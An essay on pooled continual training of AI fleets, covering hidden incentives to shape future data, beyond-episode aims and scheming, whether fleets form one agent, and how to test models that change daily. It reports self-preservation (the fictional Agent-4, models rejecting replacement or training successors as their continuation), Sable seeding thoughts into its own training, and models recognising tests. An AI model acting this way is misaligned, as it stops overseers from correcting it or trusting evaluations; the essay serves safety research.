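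Suppose a copy can attach a note saying that it has double-checked every entry. The note irritates the bookkeeper slightly, which lowers the copy's reward by 0.1. But she checks less afterwards, so next month's copy earns 1 point more. That copy gets the extra point whether or not it writes a note itself, so the point's effect on the update averages to zero, as does the effect of training on unselected output. The 0.1 reduction does affect the update, so training makes the note rarer each round, even though the fleet would earn more in the long run by writing it.

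A fleet can still change its users without being rewarded for it. A model is called *performative* if deploying it alters the environment it works in. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if the environment responds smoothly, suitable forms of repeated retraining settle on a stable policy, which does best in the environment it has produced. For example, a fleet could settle into a state where bookkeepers rarely check its work and the model is suited to bookkeepers who rarely check. This would be drift rather than an aim, because nothing in the process would have steered towards that state.

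*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) deliberately adds two terms to the training formula, one for how the policy changes the rewards and another for how it changes the environment's responses. In one of its examples, a bank's lending decisions affect people's later credit scores, so the best policy for today's applicants is not the best policy once the population has responded. On standard test problems, the method earned more reward than methods that retrain repeatedly. A company with a live fleet would have an obvious commercial interest in such a method, which would directly reward the model for shaping its users. However, the company would first need a usable estimate of how millions of users respond to changes in the model, which is a serious obstacle.

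### A game against one's past self

Whether a learner invests in its own future data depends on the training method, and sometimes on details that look harmless. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. The rewards were:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
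|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more than cooperating in the current round and lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that keeps cooperating averages 0, and one that keeps defecting averages −½. The researchers set the algorithms to count only the present reward, so the agent should learn to defect. An agent that cooperates fails the test, because it has learned to improve its own future situation.

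REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, passed the test, as expected from the cancellation above. Population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often failed. Large populations and short intervals between replacements produced the most cooperation. Adding a second REINFORCE loop around the first also produced cooperation, but only when the outer loop scored learners on more than one step.

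Surprisingly, Q-learning cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, although it had no outer loop and gave no weight to future rewards. It estimates each action's value from the rewards that have followed it. While the agent mostly cooperates, its estimate for cooperation is based mainly on rewards of 0, and while it mostly defects, its estimate for defection is based mainly on rewards of −½. Cooperation can then look about as good as defection, even though defecting gives a higher reward at every move. Krueger and colleagues think population-based training picks up the same correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before and so is in a better position.

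In a second test, the learner predicted two random numbers instead of playing a game. Its best guess for both was always zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step. Learners trained with plain gradient descent guessed zero, while population-based training often produced learners that made a bad prediction at one step to make the next one easier.

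Cursor's live training is closer to the method that passed, but a pool of forks could be closer to the ones that failed. If the server gives higher-scoring forks more weight in the merge, it is effectively doing population-based training. Suppose the forks at some firms have learned to write the reassuring note. Their bookkeepers check less, so these forks score 0.9 higher than the others (1 for the relaxed bookkeeper, minus 0.1 for the note). The weighted merge would then spread the habit to every firm.

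Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner collects the benefit of each investment. In both tests this reduced the behaviour to nearly the level of plain training, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement after every step.

It did not work in their more realistic simulation of a news site, where showing users an article raised their interest in its topic and bored users drifted away. There, population-based training predicted clicks better than plain training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in learners with more than 60% accuracy. If that holds more widely, tests on weak models would miss the problem.

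### Choosing between checkpoints

When a developer chooses which version of a pooled model to keep, that choice adds an outer loop of selection on top of training. Cursor has run A/B tests on Composer, and another company might choose between versions by the share of customers who still subscribe a month later, which depends on many conversations together. Nobody has shown that choosing between versions produced a long-term aim in a deployed model, so what follows is reasoning from how selection works.

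Suppose version A retains 90% of its firms and version B retains 90.5%, because B arranges the accounts in a way that only B can follow easily. No episode's reward reflects this, but the developer keeps B and trains it further. A test with about 29,000 firms on each version could detect a difference of half a percentage point (at two standard errors), so a big fleet lets a developer select for effects too small for any customer to notice. If retention varies across new versions with a standard deviation of half a point, and the developer keeps the better of two each month, retention rises by about 0.28 points a month, or 3.4 points in a year. This assumes error-free tests and gains that add up.

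The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, expects outer loops like this to be much weaker than training itself. That seems right in general, because the developer makes only one choice per test, while a single round of training draws on billions of tokens. A checkpoint that lasts five hours also can't go through a month-long test, so the developer would have to compare training recipes or long-lived branches of the model. But weak selection could still matter where training favours neither option, as with the layout of the accounts.

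If the company made a new assignment of customers to versions for every session, version A would share the benefit of habits that version B had taught, and this would protect in the same way as context swapping. A retention test normally keeps each customer on one version for the whole month, so it lacks this protection.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the more general argument that whatever in a model leads to behaviour that gets it selected will tend to gain influence. The developer's tests are part of that selection. For example, a developer might credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that aims only for reward would accept, which would expose its aim. A model that aims to stay in deployment would refuse, as would one with the values the developer intended. Testing can therefore remove one bad aim but leave another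 that extends further into the future.

### How long is an episode when training never stops?

Developers usually call some natural unit an episode, such as one conversation or one game of chess. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode. Training directly penalises a model for ignoring an action's consequences only within a certain period, which he calls the incentivised episode. The two can differ. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the intuitive episode was a single move, but the outer loops also rewarded agents for preparing the next move. A beyond-episode aim concerns what happens after the incentivised episode ends. Having such an aim is a precondition for what Carlsmith calls scheming, in which a model performs well in training to get power later.

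By his definition, training that runs from January to July can't have an incentivised episode longer than six months, because no later event can affect an update. If training never stops, this limit grows by a day every day, but it is only an upper limit. What the accounts copy does in January may well change the bookkeeper's habits and so affect an update in June. The June update still gives the January behaviour no credit, for the reason in the first part of this section. The actual length depends on how late a result can arrive and still count towards the reward of the action that caused it. For most of Composer's work, this is about an hour.

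Long tasks matter more here than endless training does. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that many jobs run for weeks and may push models harder towards reasoning about consequences. For instance, if the reward for doing the importer's books were the result of the year-end audit, the incentivised episode would last up to a year.

Pooling makes rewards like that more practical. When one number scores a job with T decisions, chance variation in all the other decisions hides the effect of any one of them. If each decision adds independent noise with variance σ², and a particular choice changes the reward by δ, separating its effect from the noise takes roughly

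Tσ² / δ²

completed jobs. A job with a hundred times as many decisions needs about a hundred times as many completions. One importer supplies one audit a year, but a fleet working for 10,000 firms gets 10,000. There is a catch, which is that at Cursor's pace some 1,750 newer checkpoints would have come and gone by the time the audit result arrived, and old data are a poor guide to what the current model does. A developer that wants yearly rewards would probably have to accept slower rounds or much noisier updates.

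Even a month-long episode gives the model no direct reason to care about the following year. As Carlsmith points out, training penalises a model that gives up reward this month for something later, unless the model is deliberately playing along with its training. He still thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode aims somewhat more likely, because the model practises predicting distant consequences and picks up habits of attention that would also be useful for pursuing longer-term aims. He also has an intuition that a model used to thinking a month ahead would more easily come to have aims with no time limit, but he calls it hazy and can't justify it. Within-episode aims can also be dangerous. If a month is long enough to take control of whatever assigns the reward and benefit from it, a model that wants only this month's reward has a motive to try.

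A developer can also train for long-term results without waiting for them, by having a supervisor judge whether today's work is likely to raise next year's profit. If the supervisor is hard to fool, pursuing next year's profit may score best, in which case the developer will have deliberately used short episodes to teach a long-term aim. But judgements are less precise than results. A supervisor might see that a plan will make the firm successful in three years and miss the harm it does to everyone else, so the developer can't be sure which of several long-term aims it has taught.

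### Settling conflicts between values

An aim can also outlast its task even if training doesn't reward that. Carlsmith's reason is that aims don't have a time limit unless something supplies one. A model that gets five minutes for each mathematics problem might learn the aim of having the problem solved, and nothing in that aim expires after five minutes. Training would correct the model if it spent the five minutes writing to future mathematicians for help, but would have nothing to correct if it just solved the problem. A model may also measure time in steps or words rather than by the calendar, and a limit learned in those units might cover a very different amount of calendar time in a job with long pauses.

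Reflection could make a model's aims even longer-term. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. The usual human example is a utilitarian who starts from ordinary moral intuitions and ends up wanting to maximise welfare. Ngo considers this process the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire broad, misaligned goals that would motivate it to take over.

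The accounts model might value both helping the bookkeeper and keeping honest records. These values conflict when she asks it in December to hold back an embarrassing bill until January. The model could settle the conflict by deciding that both values were really about the firm's long-term financial health. This answers the question about the bill, but it also gives the model a reason to care about next year's borrowing, who replaces the bookkeeper, and whether the firm keeps using the model.

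*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists such conflicts as one of four likely triggers. The developer is another, since Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the company hopes Claude will reach values that Claude endorses after careful reflection. A third can be an unfamiliar situation for which nobody has said what people would want. The last is a change in how the model understands the world. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, concluded that personal identity consists only of psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's. A model that valued conscious welfare and then came to doubt that consciousness exists might revise its values just as much.

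Pooling could make such a conclusion permanent and spread it to every copy. This would happen most easily if the fleet trains on the text of its sessions, because that text would contain the reasoning itself. Copies with the same weights might also settle similar conflicts in the same way, in which case averaging across copies wouldn't dilute the result.

There are good reasons to doubt that models will systematise their values. The accounts model could deal with the bill by following a narrow rule against moving bills between years, without a theory of the firm's welfare. The post reports that several other researchers disagree with its account of what triggers systematisation, and it accepts that a model could question its subgoals without ever questioning its highest-level values. Carlsmith observes that plenty of people do demanding intellectual work with no urge to systematise their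 values, and that people who do reflect often choose short-term goals anyway. The evidence so far is mostly analogy with human philosophers. But selection arguments can't rule out systematisation, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* names reflection as the most important thing that the selection model leaves out.

### Would later rounds correct a stray aim?

A frozen model with a bad aim keeps it until the next release. A pool can start correcting the aim within hours, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists faster alignment training among the possible benefits of continual learning. Carlsmith describes how a developer might correct such an aim. Suppose a model trained to collect gold coins has come to want as many as possible over all time. The developer offers it fewer coins in this episode in exchange for more later, and trains it not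 to accept. Similarly, a developer could give the accounts model a simulated month in which it can either keep the books clearly or make the firm dependent on it.

This method works for aims that show up as worse behaviour. Training has nothing to penalise if an aim never lowers reward, and it puts very little pressure on an aim that lowers reward in only a few jobs. The method also depends on the model pursuing its aim when doing so lowers its reward. Carlsmith's *The goal-guarding hypothesis* lists three requirements for scheming: the model understands its situation, has an aim that extends beyond the episode, and concludes that scoring well now is the best way to serve that aim. Such a model passes up chances to pursue its aim at the expense of reward, because it expects training to change it if it takes them. The update then reinforces the good behaviour without changing the aim, and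 a thousand more rounds may do the same.

Continued training does make scheming harder. A schemer that knows its weights are frozen can stop behaving well after release if it thinks nobody will catch it. In a pool the weights are never frozen, so the model has to keep doing good work until it sees a chance worth the risk. If what it does then can be undone, the next round can train against it, but that round comes too late if the model has emptied the importer's bank account or disabled the training process.

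It is also unclear whether a hidden aim would survive years of pooled training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that a schemer that never needs to do anything except earn reward might gradually become a model that only wants reward, as the unused parts of its motivation fade. O'Neill and colleagues taught their model twenty facts, which later training of the same weights badly eroded, and an aim could erode in the same way. But if a model reasons from its aim every time it decides to behave well, each round of reward might strengthen that reasoning along with the behaviour.

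## Would the fleet be one agent?

The fleet would probably not be one agent unless the developer designed it that way or every copy came to work towards the same outcome. It would be one learner to the extent that its shared weights keep what the copies learn. But the copies would still act separately, for different people, and mostly without knowing what the others were doing.

The number of learners doesn't tell us how many agents there are, because learning and acting can happen in different programs. A person does both with one brain, but Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning usually separates them. The training algorithm does the learning and performs no actions, and the agent it trains doesn't learn by acting. Suppose a copy doing accounts books a credit note in the morning. At noon the trainer, a separate program, adjusts the weights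 using that entry and thousands of others. By then the copy may have finished its job and stopped running.

### Six tests on 10,000 copies

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of the accounts model, each for a different firm, and the copies can't see each other's work. Every five hours the developer trains the common weights on records from all of them and sends out the result. Each round draws on 50,000 hours of work, or nearly six years. There is no agreed test of when many systems make one agent, but these six cover most of what people have in mind:

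| Test | Question | Result for the 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Common weights | Do all the copies run the same weights? | Pass, except while a new version is replacing an old one |
| Common memory | Does what one copy learns reach the others? | Fail within a round; between rounds, depends on the training |
| Common aims | Do the copies steer towards the same outcome? | Fail, since each serves its own firm |
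| Coordinated action | Do the copies fit their actions together? | Mostly fail, unless the developer gives them a way to plan |
| Continuity | Is it still the same system months later? | Pass from one round to the next; over a year, depends on the size of the updates |
| Self-image | Does the model treat the whole fleet as itself? | Fail by default, but training can change this |

Whether the fleet is one agent depends on the copies' aims and coordination. Weights, memory and continuity matter mainly for whether it is one learner. How the copies see themselves doesn't settle either question, just as an employee who says "we" doesn't make a firm an agent.

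Pooling passes on skills better than knowledge of events. After an update, a copy at the bakery may handle credit notes correctly because of a correction at the importer, but it can't say where the lesson came from or what the importer's copy is doing now. Shared notes could fill this gap if the copies read them. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes AI Village, a project in which AI agents work together. The agents write onboarding guides and lists of lessons but don't reread them, and later relearn the same lessons, although they can search the project's whole history.

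Copies can also have the same disposition without having a common aim. Suppose the importer and its supplier both use the accounts model and disagree about a credit note for €2,000. The importer's copy argues for the credit and the supplier's copy argues against it. Both have the same weights and try to get the best result for their client, but only one can succeed. Making firms depend on the model would be a common aim, because every copy could work towards it in any job. No experiment has yet shown that pooling produces such an aim.

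Identical copies can coordinate a little without communicating, because each tends to choose what the others would choose. Suppose two copies have to pick the same file name from a list of 100. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time. If the model picks one name 90% of the time, they would match at least 81% of the time (0.9²). Among 10,000 copies, about 9,000 would pick that name, but the chance that all of them would is practically zero. Shared habits could therefore support a plan that needs only a few copies or can survive many failures, but not one that fails if any one of many copies chooses differently.

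Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and set them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. It also gave them a forum, asked them to review each other's findings and had a separate agent make the final decisions, rather than relying on shared habits. The accounts copies have no forum, no review of each other's work and no separate agent to make final decisions.

Continuity depends on how much each round changes. If a round alters a random 0.1% of the model's habits, successive versions are almost identical, but after a year of about 1,750 rounds only 17% of the original habits remain untouched (0.999^1,750). People also change a great deal over the years, and we usually count them as the same because each stage grows out of the last. By that standard, the fleet stays the same agent too. A developer who wants more continuity could protect part of the model. Chan, in *What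 happens after we solve continual learning?*, borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a web of beliefs, in which experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge but rarely those at the centre. She asks whether a model could hold its basic values at the centre.

### The case for one mind

The argument that the fleet is one agent starts from how similar the copies are. If the importer's copy had the bakery's documents and instructions, it would behave as the bakery's copy does. Whatever happens to one copy can also change all of them within hours. It can therefore seem arbitrary to count 10,000 minds when the copies differ only in their inputs.

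*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of very rapid AI progress, describes a fictional laboratory whose staff begin to mean a collective of 300,000 copies when they say that "Agent-4" thinks something. Single copies don't care about being shut down, since it happens all the time in their work. The collective does try to preserve itself and gain influence, for much the same reasons as human organisations do. Doing so helps with everything else they want, and organisations that don't do it tend to lose out to those that do. The next model, Agent-5, has 400,000 copies that share a memory bank and work as a near-perfect "hive mind".

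Agent-4's drive to preserve itself would be a clear case of an aim that no individual copy has. But the copies in the scenario are unified mostly by how they are organised. They work for one laboratory on one research programme, in something like a company with its own managers and divisions. Ten thousand copies doing the bookkeeping for separate firms have no such structure. The copies' ability matters too, since even in the scenario, large organisations of an earlier model, Agent-2, are not very effective.

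In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a more tightly unified system, an AI called Sable that thinks for sixteen hours on 200,000 processors. They count all of this as one AI's thinking, which totals more than a trillion vectors, the lists of numbers in which Sable thinks. If each vector were worth one word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all. AI in Context quotes the relevant passages in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the scenario with AI in Context's own retelling.

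Sable also knows that its developer will train it the next day on its answers to mathematics problems. It considers repeating a thought that it wants all its future instances to have more of. Whether this would work depends on the training method. Take the earlier case in which 4 of 16 attempts succeed, so a success counts +0.75 and a failure −0.25. If the thought appears in all 16 attempts, the total push on it is

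4 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 = 0

and training leaves it roughly as it was. If it appears only in the 4 successes, the push is +3. Sable would have to save the thought for answers it expected to get right.

The AI would also have to care what its future instances think. So the scenario describes how an AI that already had long-term aims could use its training to pass them on. It gives no reason to think that pooling would turn copies without such aims into one agent.

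### Learning together, acting apart

Drexler argues against unity in section 16 of his report, on aggregated experience and centralised learning. He thinks people wrongly picture AI agents as individuals that each learn from their own experience. If N agents pool their experience, they collect a given amount in 1/N of the time and spread the cost of training over all of them. The developer can also test an upgrade before releasing it. His example is Tesla, which was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. A car that learned only from its own trips couldn't compete with one that learned from the whole fleet. Each car still plans and steers for itself, so two Teslas at a junction are separate drivers.

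Elsewhere in the report he gives two reasons for not treating a set of agents as a single one. First, there is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into one goal for the group. Second, somebody who deals with several agents can talk to one without the others, or ask a competitor to criticise its work. For example, the bookkeeper could give the importer's ledger to a second copy and ask it to look for mistakes, and the first copy could not influence the answer.

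Pooling makes this check less useful, because a copy with the same weights will probably overlook the same mistakes. It could also make collusion easier. According to Drexler, collusion is easier among similar actors with shared histories, and harder when actors are numerous, diverse and unable to observe each other's actions. The 10,000 copies are numerous and can't see each other's work, but they are about as similar as actors can be. To get the protection Drexler describes, the bookkeeper would need a second opinion from a different company's model.

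Drexler also expects most AI systems to have bounded tasks. A translation system, however intelligent, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. A large collection of such systems can still drift in some direction, as an economy tends to gather resources without anyone planning it. Drexler thinks it may be useful to call this drift a "will", but that it doesn't make the economy an agent. The same could be true of a fleet that gradually gets better at winning approval. But he warns that AI services working together could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and says there is no clear boundary between agents and non-agents.

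Drexler revisited the report four years later in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*. He judged that its general picture fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. One difference weakens his case. In 2019 he expected developers to build broad abilities out of specialised parts, and he found it implausible that the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving would be to train a single system. Today one set of weights does thousands of kinds of work. Unlike a system that can only translate, a general model will stick to the importer's books only if its instructions, permissions and training keep it there.

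### Would different experience make different minds?

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expects AI minds to become more diverse. He counts fewer than five prominent ones today and says they are much alike because they trained on roughly the same data. He thinks AI systems could become really different from one another once they learn from different experiences.

This is a reasonable prediction for forks. Suppose each fork moves a distance s in a random direction every round. After r rounds, two forks that never merge are typically

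s√(2r)

apart. At Cursor's pace r is about 1,750 after a year, which makes the distance about 59s. If the server merges the forks every round, they are only about 1.4s apart just before each merge, and the distance returns to zero afterwards. Real forks might separate faster, because a firm's work keeps pushing its fork in the same direction.

Full pooling would therefore keep the copies within one fleet alike. Patel's prediction could still hold between companies, since each company's pool would learn from different customers. There would then be as many distinct learners as pools. Chan leaves that number open and offers two scenarios. In one, every Fortune 500 company has a model that learns about its business and updates every minute, which would make 500 learners. In the other, half the world's adults have an assistant that keeps learning about their lives, which would make billions.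 Merging those assistants' changes back into one model would leave a single learner and remove much of the diversity Patel expects.

### A group view that most members reject

A group can be an agent even if its members are not alike. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right. Part of their argument is that a group's views can differ from those of its members.

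Suppose three forks of the accounts model have to decide together whether to book a bill. The firm books a bill if it is valid (p) and the goods have arrived (q).

| | Valid (p) | Arrived (q) | Book it (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fork 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Fork 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each fork is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". If the group votes only on p and q and then infers "p and q" from the results, it books the bill even though two of the three forks would refuse. If there were three conditions and each fork doubted a different one, the same procedure would book a bill that every fork would refuse.

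Other voting rules don't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that a group can't always reach complete and consistent views if it decides each proposition from its members' opinions on that proposition alone, uses the same rule for every proposition and gives every member equal weight. To be consistent, a group must sometimes overrule its members on something.

Averaging weights can have a similar effect. Suppose each fork stores its opinions on p and q as separate scores, +1 for yes and −1 for no. The average score for p is

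(1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 1/3

and the average for q is the same. Both are positive, so a merged model that works out the conclusion from these scores will book the bill. But the forks might instead have learned whether to book the bill as a separate habit. Those scores average (1 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −1/3, and the merged model accepts both conditions but still refuses to book. Nothing in the arithmetic makes the merged model consistent.

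Averaging also differs from voting because strong opinions count for more. If fork 3 scored the bill's validity at −3, the average for p would be −1/3, and one fork would have outweighed the other two. A single model trained on all the forks' answers, if it learned to predict them, would instead put the chance of a yes at 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for both together. These probabilities are consistent, and the conflict appears only when someone turns each one into a yes or a no.

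The biggest difference from a committee is that the merged model replaces all three forks, so after the merge every copy holds the view that most of the forks rejected. Committee members who lose a vote keep their opinions, so a committee can go on holding a view that most of its members reject.

List (2021) applies the theory to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He compares AI systems with organisations, since both can be goal-directed agents that aren't human, and tentatively argues that some AI systems could be responsible for their actions, as companies can. A company has procedures for forming a plan and people who carry it out in its name. The accounts fleet has neither, because each copy acts for its own client and the developer decides what to train. The fleet would be a much better candidate for group agency if a manager copy assigned the work and settled conflicts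 between the others.

Even that might not convince someone who doubts that group agents exist. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals align their intentions. In those terms, a well-managed fleet could be 10,000 individuals with closely aligned intentions, without also being a group agent.

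### What does a model take itself to be?

The number of selves in the fleet depends on what "I" refers to in a copy's output. If it refers to the current weights, the fleet has about five selves a day, one after another. If it refers to a single conversation, the fleet has 240,000 a day, assuming each copy handles one conversation an hour. If it refers to the whole line of versions, the fleet has only one self.

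Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory, not to the abstract model or the hardware. He calls this entity a quasi-agent, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On his view, the accounts fleet would contain a great many of them. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) concludes that, to the extent that a model has a self, it is the Assistant character. The paper reports that a model can tell its own writing from that of people and other models after a sentence or two. Earlier studies had found this ability in some models trained to act as assistants but not in models without that training. All 10,000 copies would share the Assistant character, even though each has its own conversation.

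Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether a model's self-image affects its choices. They trained five open models to describe themselves in one of five ways: as their weights, as one running process, as a family of models, as a goal or as a set of preferences. The 1,200 short dialogues for each description said what the model was and when it would end, but nothing about what it should want. Hao and Ho then asked each model whether an identical deployment elsewhere was the model itself. They also asked it to approve or reject several proposals. The average results were:

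| Self-description | Says the identical deployment is "me" | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Approves an extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

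Without the added training, the models almost never regarded an identical deployment as themselves, so the accounts copies would probably fail the self-image test by default. A small amount of training changed this and also made the models more willing to approve extra copies of themselves, although the copies had no practical use and there was nothing in the dialogues about wanting any.

The family description suits a pooled fleet best. The 39% figure for this description understates how much these models identified with the other deployment, because those that answered "no" typically said both deployments were parts of one self. Models with this description became 27 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to end their model series, but less likely to reject each other kind of change.

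Models that identified with their weights became 45 points more likely to reject a plan to replace those weights and delete every copy of the old ones. A pool does nearly the same thing every five hours, so a model that identifies with its weights might object to the rounds. But by Hao and Ho's definition, such a self ends only when its weights no longer exist anywhere, so keeping the old checkpoints might remove the objection.

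Self-image also affected what the models did in another scenario, where they had to set up a more capable successor for an operator. Models with no added description made the successor follow the operator 96% of the time. Those that identified with a family, a goal or a set of preferences trained it as their own continuation 43% to 48% of the time. A similar preference could matter in a fleet whose copies help prepare the next round's training data. But Hao and Ho trained each version only once, and all these results are choices between labelled options in imagined situations, so they don't show that a model would act this way in a real one.

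Instructions can also change a model's self-image without training. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers told each model that it was a different one. The models' preferences tended to follow the assigned identity. This was clearest when the identity was Claude, perhaps because the models already favored Claude and so accepted the claim more easily. The importer and the bakery could therefore give their copies different self-images, even though the copies run the same weights.

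## How can a model that changes every day be checked?

A developer can test a pooled model before every release, because each round produces only one new version. But a test short enough to fit between rounds will miss rare behaviour and may miss slow drift. So the developer also needs a fixed version to compare against, limits on how much the model can change, and a way to return to an earlier version.

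### Why test results expire

Tests before release cover one set of weights. Those weights ordinarily stay in service for months, but at Cursor's pace a new checkpoint replaces them within hours.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Some people who object to a refusal are security professionals with a good reason for asking. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies users, it learns that people who push back usually deserve help, and it gradually refuses less often. The earlier test result on refusals is then no longer accurate, even though nobody has attacked the assistant.

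Until now, developers have mostly done their safety training last, so no later training could undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage. The idea follows Samuel Knoche's earlier warning, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, about alignment research that assumes frozen weights. In a pool, training on customers' work comes last and changes the same weights that the safety training did.

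The order of training seems to matter. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to behave in a certain way, then trained it on ordinary practice material to restore its scores on science questions. The scores recovered, but the trained behaviour faded. When they mixed the same material in from the start, the model kept both the behaviour and the scores. The two results come from separate runs, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The effect of safety examples would therefore probably last longer if they were part of every round's data than if they were used in a single course of training before release.

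Filtering training data also loses some of its value. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the original data, but a model that keeps learning may encounter it during deployment. An attacker could also supply the material one piece at a time, which is harder to spot than a whole dataset.

### Testing every checkpoint

Cursor already runs its test suites before each release, so frequent testing is possible. Thorough safety testing costs more, and Chan argues that current methods are too expensive to repeat continually. She suggests some cheaper checks. Small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity can do about as well as a second language model applied to its output, at a fraction of the cost. Metamorphic tests change a detail that shouldn't matter and check that the model's behavior stays the same. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by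 day and by night, even after the laws change, and the accounts model should treat a credit note the same way whatever the supplier is called. Testers can run these checks without knowing the correct answers, but the checks can't catch a model that is wrong in the same way every time. Chan doubts that her suggestions would be enough, and nobody had yet applied them to continual learning when she made them.

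*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests how small a change a behavioural test can detect. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. He also compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to see how much results vary by chance. With 180 questions each on self-interest and on accepting oversight, plus 35 harmful requests, his method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. A single overall score would have missed the drift because the drift was concentrated in particular traits.

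One of the models could reason before answering. When it did, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the answers from the same weights shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. So a fleet could pass tests run with reasoning on and still misbehave for customers who turn it off to save money.

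Testing every round also raises statistical problems. Small drifts in behaviour add up, as small weight changes do. A drift of 0.01 percentage points per round would come to 17.5 points over a year's 1,750 rounds, so the developer has to compare each version with a fixed checkpoint rather than the previous version. False alarms are harder to avoid, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 of them a year, and a stricter threshold would miss more real changes.

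Chan warns that the model may also adapt to the tests if developers run the same evaluations repeatedly, especially if the results feed back into training. Even without that feedback, a developer that discards every failing checkpoint will keep any that pass only because they recognise the test. Using new questions each time would help, but it would make the results harder to compare.

### Testing where the learning leads

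Testing a model once can't show what it will become as it keeps learning. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as it learns. Before release, evaluators would have it learn from many simulated sessions in a sandbox. Some simulated users would behave normally, and others would try to corrupt the system. At intervals, the evaluators would pause the learning and run ordinary tests.

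The recorded paths would then be used to train a second model, called a predictive monitor. The monitor uses the system's current state and incoming work to forecast how the system's behaviour will change, ideally early enough for someone to intervene. For the accounts fleet, evaluators could simulate a year in which bookkeepers check the model's work less when it seems reliable, and see whether the model starts to encourage them to check less, which a test on release day couldn't reveal.

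Pacchiardi and colleagues see two possible obstacles. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until forecasts fail, as they do for the weather. If a difference between two systems grew by 1% per round, it would double every 70 rounds, or about two weeks. Over a year it would grow more than 30 million-fold, unless something limited it. The second is that a system may have several states it can settle into. Every simulated path might end in a good state while some unusual run of real jobs leads to a bad one. Good runs can't rule out this problem, however many there are, although a single bad example would prove that it exists.

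One suggestion is to choose learning methods that make differences shrink. If a gap shrank by 1% per round, it would halve in about 69 rounds. Developers could also add circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when the monitor can no longer predict the system well.

Pooling might make the model's changes easier to predict, since no single customer supplies much of the training. But the sandbox would have to simulate a population of customers who react to the model and to each other. The pooled model also has only one real training path, so the developer can't learn from an early failure in one fork before other forks reach the same point.

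### A little character training in every round

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes daily character training, which the developer could use to keep correcting the model if customers' work keeps changing it. Cursor would have to add this training to its loop, since the account by Jackson and colleagues doesn't mention any.

The closest experiment gives little reason to rely on it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model with 20 billion weights to follow a short constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking those rules.

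In one test, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. In a model without character training, the rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60% by then and had roughly caught up after 120 steps. When the researchers also rewarded following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm learned about as slowly, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

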